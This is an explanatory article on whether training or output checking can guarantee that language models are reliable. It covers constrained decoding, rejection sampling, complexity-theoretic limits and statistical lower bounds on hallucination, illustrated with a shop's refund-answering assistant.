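# Training language models for guaranteed reliability: what can be built in during training and what must be checked afterwards

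## What would it mean to guarantee that a language model is reliable?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on them, and businesses use them to answer customers, write software and summarise records. Their errors are often hard to spot because wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. A model's reliability is how consistently its outputs meet a stated requirement over repeated runs and varied inputs. Some developers promise to guarantee reliability, either by training the model differently or by checking its outputs. Whether such a promise is believable depends mostly on what "guarantee" means, and people use the word in three quite different ways.

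Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer 10,000 customer questions about refunds a month. The shop's written policy allows a full refund for 30 days after delivery, store credit until day 60, and nothing after that. A reply is correct if it offers the customer exactly what the policy allows for that order.

### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) points out that nothing in this process checks whether the output is correct.

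Suppose a customer asks how many days she has for a full refund, and the model puts 97% on "30", 2% on "60" and scatters the last 1% over the rest of its vocabulary. One customer in fifty then reads "60", and the same customer may get the right number in the morning and the wrong one at night. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

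$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so small risks accumulate: if each of 20 tokens carries a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the reply as a whole carries about 2%. Developers can switch off the random draw and always take the most probable token. That makes the assistant more repeatable, which is not the same as correct. If "60" happened to be the top token for some phrasing of the question, every customer who used that phrasing would get it.

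The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model assigns high probability to the texts in an enormous training set. Formally, they minimise the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts $x$, where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

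For reliability the important variety is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the score. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper about generating training problems, gives the objective in compact form. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right].$$

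Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the reference model puts 90% on "30" and 10% on "60", and the model in training puts 99% and 1%, the divergence of the model in training from the reference is about 0.07. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward.

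The objective is an average, so raising the shop's assistant from 99.9% correct to 100% adds only 0.001 to the expected reward. Rare errors therefore provide only a weak training signal. The objective also requires a way to check answers. Mathematics and coding allow deterministic checks, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, while open-ended tasks need a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model scores. For example, a program can check the number of days in a refund reply, but judging whether the reply explains things clearly requires a rubric.

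### Errors, confidence and abstention

An output is an error only if it violates the specification, the written requirement that separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their theory on this distinction. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and analyse how often a model produces errors, however the two are defined. A hallucination is a narrower kind of error, a plausible but false statement. For example, they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only "if you know", and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A misspelt greeting is also an error if the specification covers spelling, but it is not a hallucination. Misspellings are less of a risk to a shop than false claims like the nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, which the *International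 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among documented failures.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, tasks with a stated confidence of 80% should succeed 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). In the usual analogy to weather forecasts, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

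A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. If an assistant attaches 99.9% confidence to each of its 10,000 refund answers and gets 9,990 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. But its confidence is useless for locating the ten wrong answers, because it is the same for all of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure whether a model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

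Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or passing the customer to a member of staff. Coverage is the share of questions that the model does answer. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for a different quantity, the chance that a set of candidate answers contains the right one.) An error figure means little without the coverage. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A shop could build such a system in an afternoon, but it would answer so few questions that most customers would have to phone instead.

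### Three promises under one name

A guarantee, as opposed to a measured average, is a proved statement about errors that holds under stated assumptions. The statement can take any of these forms:

1. Zero violations: no output ever violates the specification.
2. A bounded error rate: errors stay below a stated rate on a stated distribution of inputs.
3. Checked answers: each accepted answer comes with a check that it is correct.

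Zero violations is a claim about what the model could produce, and a clean record does not establish it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, write the requirement as a function $b$ that equals 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, and demand that

$$p(y) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; b(y) = 1.$$

Every output that has any chance of appearing must be acceptable. Suppose the shop's assistant has a one in 100,000 chance of error on each question. It has about a 90% chance of getting through a month of 10,000 questions without a mistake, but it still fails this requirement. A model that can generate only one acceptable sentence is useless, yet it meets the requirement trivially, as Kim and colleagues observe. They therefore also require the constrained model to stay as close as possible to the original in KL divergence.

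A bounded error rate is more modest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, consider a guarantee on every output difficult, if not impossible, for factual text, and aim instead for

$$\mathbb{P}(y \text{ is factual and correct}) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where the user picks $\alpha$ and the probability runs over some distribution of questions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 gives the 99.9% accuracy that sounds close to perfect. Over 10,000 refund questions it allows about 10 wrong answers. If the assistant just meets the bound and errors strike independently, the monthly count will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, and the chance of a month with none is roughly one in 22,000.

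The 99.9% accuracy figure doesn't identify the ten customers who got a wrong answer. To find them, the shop would have to review all 10,000 replies, which would take 167 hours at a minute each, and a tired reviewer may miss errors that look plausible. The errors may also be unevenly spread. If all ten fall among the 100 customers who paid with a gift card, those customers face a 10% error rate even though overall accuracy is still 99.9%.

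The bound also depends on its assumptions. The method of Mohri and Hashimoto uses past questions with known answers to set a threshold, and the proof requires that future questions be exchangeable with those. Roughly, this means that they all come from the same source and their order carries no information. If the shop introduces a special holiday policy in December, the guarantee no longer holds for a threshold set in October. A measured accuracy of 99.9% on a test set is weaker still, since it only records the results of that test.

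Checked answers are for a person who wants to know whether one particular reply is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and receives the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score does not guarantee that this answer is correct. The paper proposes a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, sometimes with the help of a proof that the model supplies. A verifier is trustworthy if it is sound, meaning that for every question and every wrong answer, the probability that it accepts is at most some small number $s$.

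In the shop, each reply could include the order number and the policy clause that applies, and a short program could look up the delivery date, count the days and compare. Suppose the program accepts 9,700 replies and sends 300 to staff, including the ten wrong ones and 290 correct ones that it could not confirm. Coverage is then 97%. If $s$ is one in a thousand and the model produces ten wrong replies a month, an error would get through about once in eight years. For a plain lookup in accurate records, $s$ can be zero, and the system as a whole then also meets the zero-violations promise, though with lower coverage.

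Amit and colleagues distinguish what holds in the worst case from what holds only on average. Soundness holds for every input and against any model, including one built to deceive the verifier. The rate at which a given model convinces the verifier is an average over a distribution of questions, and it can be low. With a poor model, a sound verifier would still protect the shop's customers from wrong answers, but they would get hardly any answers.

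### Where an intervention acts

Training-time methods change the model itself. The shop's supplier could edit the training data, for example by deleting pages that describe last year's refund policy. Ji and colleagues warn that the effect of such edits is very hard to predict at the scale of pretraining, and cite a study in which filtering made harmful text less likely but also lowered scores on standard benchmarks. The supplier could instead change the training objective, for example by giving a negative reward for wrong answers. It could also change the architecture, the layout of the network that turns text into probabilities. The architecture limits how much text the model can take in at once, and training won't help if the policy document exceeds that limit.

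Inference-time methods act while the finished model runs, without changing its weights. Some change the sampling procedure. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) described a feature that makes a model's output follow a template of named fields, such as an order number and an amount. After each token, the software works out which tokens the template permits next and sets the probability of all others to zero. Other methods filter text that the model has already produced. A filter blocks the text, removes parts of it or requests another attempt. Drawing outputs until one passes is called rejection sampling, and it takes an average of two draws if half of the outputs pass and a thousand if one in a thousand passes.

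The same check can be used both during and after training. The shop's day-counting program could supply the reward during training, which makes correct replies more frequent. After training, it can check every reply and stop the wrong ones. A guarantee may therefore hold for a whole system but not for the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with other components. A buyer who is offered a guarantee should ask whether it covers the model or the whole system.

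### Build it in, or check it afterwards?

Critics of filters say that filtering leaves the faulty probabilities in the model, so the model repeats the same error with the next customer. Every check takes computing time and delays the reply, and each blocked reply needs a second attempt or a person. The critics' most serious objection is that filters miss the errors that matter. A polite, well-formed reply that offers a full refund on day 45 will pass any filter that looks only for abusive language or broken formatting, and a filter that could catch it would have to work out the right answer itself. Dan Klein, a co-founder of the start-up Scaled Cognition, argues for reasons like these in The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* that reliability belongs in the architecture.

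Defenders of checks reply that training only shifts probabilities. Kim and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every wrong reply that was possible before remains possible. They also prove that, in general, training alone cannot reach the ideal constrained model. With OpenAI's template feature, for example, training the model to follow complicated templates brought it to 93% on the company's own benchmark, and restricting which tokens it could output brought it to 100%.

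That result is strong evidence that a model's output can be made to fit a template, but much weaker evidence that the content will be true. OpenAI itself warned that the values inside a valid template can still be wrong, and that a refusal or a reply cut off by the length limit can break even the format. The defenders have a strong case when a program can decide whether an output meets the specification. For most free-running prose, no program can decide this, so the filter is often another trained model, and the argument about shifting probabilities applies to it too. The critics are right that better training can remove errors no available filter would catch. But better training only lowers the error rate, and someone still has to prove a bound on that rate before it counts as a guarantee.

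Training and checking can be combined. Kim and colleagues first train a model to meet the requirement as often as they can, then apply rejection sampling to its outputs. The sampling step enforces the requirement, and the training reduces the number of drafts it discards.

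## Can training alone make an error impossible?

Training can make an error extremely rare, but it cannot make the error impossible in a language model of standard design. The fullest argument, from Kim and colleagues, has two parts. First, fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero. Second, even a method that could reach zero would, for some requirements, have to solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast algorithm.

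### The ideal model

Write $a(y)$ for the probability that the original model produces the text $y$, and keep $b(y)$ for the constraint, 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. The ideal model drops every unacceptable text and keeps the others in their original proportions:

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,b(y).$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z$ is also the original model's acceptance rate, the share of its outputs that satisfy the constraint.

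The proportions matter because they reflect much of what the model has learned. Suppose the original model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than that they were first cultivated in Africa, and the constraint allows both sentences. Kim and colleagues point out that the factor is still 100 under $g$. A model that met the constraint but changed this factor could get more facts wrong.

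Among all distributions that never violate the constraint, $g$ has the lowest KL divergence from the original model. That divergence is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the fraction of the original model's outputs that satisfy the constraint. It is about 0.69 if half of the outputs pass and about 6.1 if one in 435 passes.

A formula for $g$ is not enough to generate text from it. We can compute $a(y)b(y)$ for a finished text, but a language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time, so it needs the probability of the next token given the text so far. Under $g$, that probability depends on every way the text might continue.

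### Why fine-tuning never reaches zero

The obvious way to train a model to avoid the token "bad" is to sample many texts from it, delete those that contain "bad" and fine-tune it on the rest. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a similar procedure with five banned ingredients, including garlic and butter. A model writes recipes, a find-and-replace program swaps each banned ingredient for a fixed substitute, and the model then trains on the cleaned recipes. This sort of training can make garlic unlikely but not impossible, because of the last step in the network's calculation.

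In that step the network has a score $z_i$ for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so every token with a finite score has a positive probability. If "bad" scores 20 points below its only serious competitor, its probability is about two in a billion. Its probability would be zero only if its score were minus infinity. A whole text also has a positive probability, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Kim and colleagues also apply the argument to reinforcement learning and to training on pairs of better and worse answers, since both keep the softmax.

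In practice, however, computers round very small numbers to zero, and many systems sample only from the most probable tokens. Both can stop "bad" from appearing, but because they remove tokens only for being improbable, they also remove rare correct words and keep an error if it is the most probable token.

### Masking removes the error and distorts the rest

The alternative to retraining is token masking, also called constrained decoding, which OpenAI uses for its template feature. At every step, software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. To determine which tokens may come next, OpenAI converts each template into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth.

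Masking makes "bad" impossible, but the result is usually not $g$. We can see why with a model that writes only two tokens. The first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the second token is "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time. After B, it is "bad" 10% of the time and "good" 90% of the time.

| Text | Original model | Ideal $g$ | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 5% | 10% | 50% |
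| A bad | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| B good | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| B bad | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The original model writes "B good" nine times as often as "A good", and $g$ keeps that ratio. With masking, the model picks A or B before the mask blocks anything, so half of the texts start with A. The mask then leaves "good" as the only option, which raises its probability from 10% to 100% after A and from 90% to 100% after B. As a result, "A good" and "B good" become equally common. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general rule that masking raises a text's probability more when the options left by the mask had less probability along that text's path.

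Kim and colleagues give the more natural example of a ban on the word "malaria". A text that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" is likely to continue with the forbidden word, so such openings become rarer under $g$. A masked model writes them as often as before and then has to end the sentence some other way, perhaps with a false statement.

Masking can have worse side effects than a shifted ratio. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that masked models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and that smaller models do so more often. A strict template can also keep the model from reasoning before it answers. *CRANE* (2025) proves, assuming a standard conjecture about computation, that a model restricted to a one-token yes-or-no answer cannot solve some problems in general, such as whether a path connects two points in a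 network. The fix is to let the model reason before the restricted part begins. One of OpenAI's sample templates has a field for reasoning steps before the final answer, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes conditioning the masked output on a draft.

The distortion itself also has a cure in principle. The correct probability of the next token under $g$ is proportional to

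$$a(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P_a(\text{valid ending} \mid \text{text so far, token}).$$

In the toy case this gives $0.5 \times 0.1$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.9$ for B, which is the ideal split of 10 to 90. For a real model the second factor is a sum over too many continuations to add up. Some researchers estimate this sum with a hidden Markov model, an older and simpler kind of text model for which the sum is practical to compute. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that methods of this kind satisfied hard constraints such as required keywords 100% of the time, compared with 47.0% to 98.8% for earlier methods. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that every text its method returns satisfies the constraint, and that poor estimates affect only how often each text appears. Both methods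 need rules simple enough for a finite-state machine to check, such as a list of required words.

### Why no training method can always succeed

A better training method could teach the model to look ahead by itself in the toy case, where it only has to learn to start with A 10% of the time. This cannot work in general if P is not equal to NP. Under that assumption, Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues shows that there are an efficient autoregressive model $a$ and an efficiently checkable constraint $b$ for which no efficient autoregressive model has the distribution $g$. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the text, which holds for all the standard architectures. That P is not equal to NP is a widely believed conjecture, which roughly means that for some problems anyone can check a solution quickly but no algorithm can always find one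 quickly.

The proof uses one of these problems, called 3SAT. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether any choice of values meets all of the conditions. The model writes a problem, a # sign and then a proposed solution, for example

$$x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \;;\; \lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \;\#\; 1\;1\;0.$$

The first condition is met when $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true. The second is met when $x_1$ or $x_3$ is false. Setting $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 1 1 0 meets both conditions, while 0 1 0 fails the first.

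1. Let $a$ be a model that can write every text of this form, with right and wrong solutions alike.
2. Let $b$ accept a text only if the proposed solution works. A short program can check this quickly.
3. Under $g$, the possible texts are then exactly those with a working solution, so no possible text begins with an unsolvable problem.
4. Suppose an efficient model $a'$ matched $g$. Anyone could feed it a problem and multiply the probabilities it gives to the problem's tokens. The product would be positive if the problem has a solution and zero otherwise. That would be a fast test for 3SAT, which contradicts the assumption.

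The proof depends only on which texts a model can produce, not on how probable they are. It shows that no efficient model can rule out every wrong solution without also losing some right ones. A model can still avoid all errors if it gives up enough correct outputs, for example by reciting a single solved problem.

Theorem 1 adapts a result from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). Under a slightly stronger assumption, that paper shows that bigger models do not solve the problem, because the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, however much data and computing power went into training. It also constructs a case in which no efficient model gets the next-token probabilities right even to within a fixed factor, so efficient models may be unable even to approximate them closely.

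These are worst cases, though, and the researchers built them to be hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that finding the most probable valid text can be as hard as 3SAT even if the constraint only fixes where the text must end, but the model in that result is contrived. Some cases are easy, such as a constraint that the text must begin with certain words. For everyday constraints like a single forbidden word, Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for neural language models. They doubt that one exists but have not proved that none does. Nobody has shown that a shop's refund policy is one of the hard cases.

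The 3SAT example is difficult because the model has to write the problem before its solution. A model that first chose the values in hidden text, and then wrote a problem to fit them, would never have to solve anything. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text of moderate length before the visible output lets an autoregressive model escape the limit on which texts it can make possible. This matters more now than it did in 2021, because reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The forum post *Theoretical Limitations of Autoregressive Models* derives a similar limit from the assumptions behind cryptography, and that limit also depends on order. A program can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them and print the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to print the product before choosing the primes must then factor it.

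However, a model that uses hidden reasoning still generates each token through a softmax, so every token of the reasoning and the answer has some chance of being wrong. I would therefore put more weight on the zero-probability argument than on Theorem 1 when judging a vendor's promise.

### Training first, then discarding what fails

Kim and colleagues call their combination of training and rejection sampling GUARD. It gives up on an exact match: the trained model $a'$ only approximates $g$, and rejection sampling returns only texts that satisfy $b$. Their Theorem 2 shows what the approximation costs. If $g'$ is the distribution of the returned texts, then

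$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log(\text{acceptance rate of } a').$$

Discarding failures divides the probability of each valid text by the acceptance rate, so $g/a'$ equals $g/g'$ divided by that rate. Taking logarithms and averaging over $g$ gives the equation.

The first term on the right measures how far the returned texts are from the ideal, and the second measures wasted drafts. Neither can be negative, so reducing the left side puts a ceiling on both. If training brings it down to 0.5, for instance, at least 61% of drafts pass. In the toy case, suppose training produces a model that starts with A 20% of the time and follows either letter with "bad" 5% of the time:

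| Method | Drafts that pass | Distance from ideal | Cost of waste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, redrawing failures | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Masking | 100% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Trained model, redrawing failures | 95% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Redrawing from the original model gives exactly $g$, but it can be very slow. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up without any training by storing each failed beginning and subtracting its probability from later draws. In the toy case, removing "A bad" after it first comes up raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 91% and keeps the valid texts in their ratio of 10 to 90.

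*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that redrawing has no fixed limit on the number of attempts. A service must therefore stop at some point and abstain. If 41.6% of drafts pass, about one request in 217 will fail ten times in a row.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two tasks that the original models rarely got right. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". Before training, only 0.23% of its outputs did, so it needed an average of about 435 drafts per accepted text. After training, 41.6% did, and the average fell to about 2.4.

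The researchers compared several ways of training the model. Fine-tuning on accepted samples soon stopped improving results, partly because so few samples passed. Distributional policy gradient, which samples texts from the model throughout training, did better. It gives the most weight to valid texts that the model still produces too rarely, so the supply of useful examples grows as the model improves. The best version started from a model first trained on outputs generated with a prompt asking for the word.

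Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but "amazing" then appeared mostly near the beginning, and the writing became more generic. A cruder method let the model write 29 tokens freely and forced "amazing" into the last position if it had not yet appeared. The KL divergence of $g$ from that method was 6.06, compared with 0.633 for GUARD.

The second task was to give a sad story a happy ending. The model was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fine-tuned on short stories. It received two gloomy opening sentences, and a story passed if a separate sentiment classifier gave its last sentence a positivity score above 0.98. The share of stories that passed rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

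These savings are large and support the theory well. But both models are tiny by current standards, the texts are only a few sentences long, and neither task requires factual accuracy. The final check was also still needed, because most drafts failed this one requirement even after the training that targeted it.

### How rare can training make an error?

For many users, an error that occurs once in a billion replies might as well be impossible. The usual objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives an idea of what training aims for. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a paper that shares two authors with the GUARD work, show that the best possible solution of that objective is a softened version of $g$:

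$$p_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta},$$

where $v$ is the 0-or-1 reward and $\beta$ again sets how heavily divergence from the original model counts. A correct answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so a model that was right half the time would end up wrong about once in 22,000 answers. With $\beta = 0.05$ it would be wrong about once in 485 million. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the softened version approaches $g$ itself.

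Those figures describe a perfect solution on the training questions. Actual training falls short of that, and the model may do worse on new questions. Training also tends to make the model's outputs less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. A standard reinforcement-learning method made the model's first attempt much more likely to succeed. But when each model had 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one. On one problem they examined, the trained model produced the same proof all 16 times.

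They attribute this to the way training measures distance from the target. The usual objective penalises wrong answers heavily but hardly penalises forgetting some of the right ones. Their alternative has an adjustable setting that preserves more variety, but they acknowledge that more attempts then fail the check. Where such failures would be dangerous, they suggest GUARD, which again requires checking the finished output.

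Some applications don't need varied outputs. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) found that methods that try to match a whole distribution did not significantly outperform plain reward maximisation on moral-reasoning tasks. A shop that answers refund questions would be satisfied with the same correct wording every time. Theorem 1 hardly matters in that case, because the shop doesn't need the valid outputs that are lost. Even so, the softmax still gives every wrong answer a nonzero probability.

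Some recent work does the opposite of building rules into the model. Kim (2026, not the Kim of the GUARD paper) notes in *Constraint-Aware Training* that if a model will run behind a mask, it doesn't need to learn to avoid the tokens the mask blocks. In a controlled synthetic experiment, training that left this to the mask produced lower prediction loss with the same model size and data. However, a model trained this way depends on its mask, because its training did not teach it to avoid forbidden tokens.

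### When there is no reliable check

GUARD's guarantees are all relative to $b$. If $b$ accepts a bad text, so does the whole system, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In their story experiment, one accepted story is about a badly behaved boy called Mike who learns from his mistakes, but it ends, "This gift has made a huge difference to my son," although no gift or son has been mentioned before. The story was accepted because $b$ was a classifier in this experiment, and the ending was cheerful enough to pass it.

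The same problem arises with a biography or a summary of medical research, because no program can decide whether the text is true. If $b$ were a trained classifier, the guarantee would cover only the classifier's output, not the truth of the text. Filtering such text can at best provide a weaker, statistical guarantee.

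## Why do models make errors even when their training data is correct?

A base model makes errors even when its training data is correct because pretraining teaches it to imitate text in general, including true statements that are not in the training set. For many kinds of fact, a model cannot use the training set to distinguish an unseen true statement from a false one of the same form. If it generates unseen statements as often as they occur in real text, some of them will therefore be false.

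### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a lower bound on how often base models hallucinate. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. Their example is a sentence about what a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and a stranger's birthday is another. The bound does not cover inequalities such as 17 < 252395, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

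The setting is deliberately favourable to the model. The training set has $n$ documents drawn independently from one unchanging source. Each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true.

Statisticians use the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, to estimate how much such a training set has missed. The chance that the next fact is new roughly equals the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose we add one more document to the set. Its fact is new if it appears exactly once in the enlarged set. Since the added document is drawn in the same way as the others, the chance of this is the expected share of facts that appear once. If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday statements appear once, about 20% of further statements will give birthdays that the training set lacks.

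Calibration then makes these errors unavoidable. Calibration here is a property of the model's probabilities, not of any confidence expressed in its output. A model is calibrated if, for any probability $z$, the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in real text. Such a model has to give unseen birthday statements about 20% of its probability in total, because that is their share of real text. Its training data doesn't show which of a stranger's 365 possible dates is right, and 364 of them are wrong. So about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false.

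The formal bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3\rho}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true facts to plausible falsehoods. For 99% certainty, the last term is about $6.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is tiny for a large training set, and the term before it is $300\rho$. For lunches, $300\rho$ is negligible because each true combination of person, food, place and reason has an enormous number of false alternatives. For birthdays, $\rho$ is 1/364 and $300\rho$ is about 0.8, which makes the bound uninformative, so the birthday example needs the sharper theorem of 2025.

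No one can raise the lower bound much in general. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen exactly once in training.

The theorem also implies that some familiar hallucinations, such as invented books and articles, have another cause. Real books and articles usually appear many times in a large training set, in catalogues, CVs and other people's references, so there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent new ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. A small shop's refund policy may appear on only one web page, so recalling it is closer to the birthday case for a base model.

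The proof assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model can learn their habits. Real documents also contain several overlapping facts, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

### From generating text to recognising it

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to every kind of error. Their method turns any language model into a classifier that decides whether a text is valid. If valid texts and errors are hard to tell apart, the model must generate errors.

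Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ texts in them. The classifier faces a test in which half of the texts are valid and come from the training distribution $p$, and the other half are random picks from $E$. It accepts a text if the model $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The bound is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

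- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong. The subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid".
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model generates a text the classifier accepts and the probability that real text is of that kind.

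The proof is short. The test is half valid texts and half errors, so $2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid texts it rejects.

1. Suppose it accepts a share $f$ of all errors. Each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least $f$.
2. Suppose it rejects a share $r$ of valid text. By the definition of $\delta$, the model generates rejected texts with a probability of at least $r-\delta$. At most $|V|$ of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rejected errors therefore have a total probability of at least $r-\delta-|V|/|E|$.
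3. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use a version with questions, in which $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the possible answers to one question. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, so that about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model answers the other 80% correctly and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each unseen birthday.

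Each possible date for a stranger then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects all of them, including the right one, so it misclassifies half of the test texts about strangers. That makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ 10%. We double this to 20% and subtract 2/364, or 0.55%, because there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model is calibrated, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is about 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

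A finite training set of $N$ examples requires a further deduction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$. With a million examples, the deduction is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%. With a billion, it is half a percentage point.

The classifier can also fail because the model is too simple to make the necessary distinction, even when no facts are missing. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it is more than two words back. If both versions are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has.

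Letter counting is a newer example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better training can remove this kind of error, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

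### Two models that never err

Kalai and colleagues concede that some models make no errors, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only repeats random examples from its error-free training data. The bound still holds for both because $\delta$ is large.

If 1% of the training answers are "I don't know", the model that always gives this answer has a $\delta$ of 0.99. Suppose again that 20% of real text is absent from the training set. The classifier accepts everything generated by the model that repeats its data, but only 80% of real text, so $\delta$ is 0.2. This $\delta$ cancels the 20% error rate that the bound would otherwise require.

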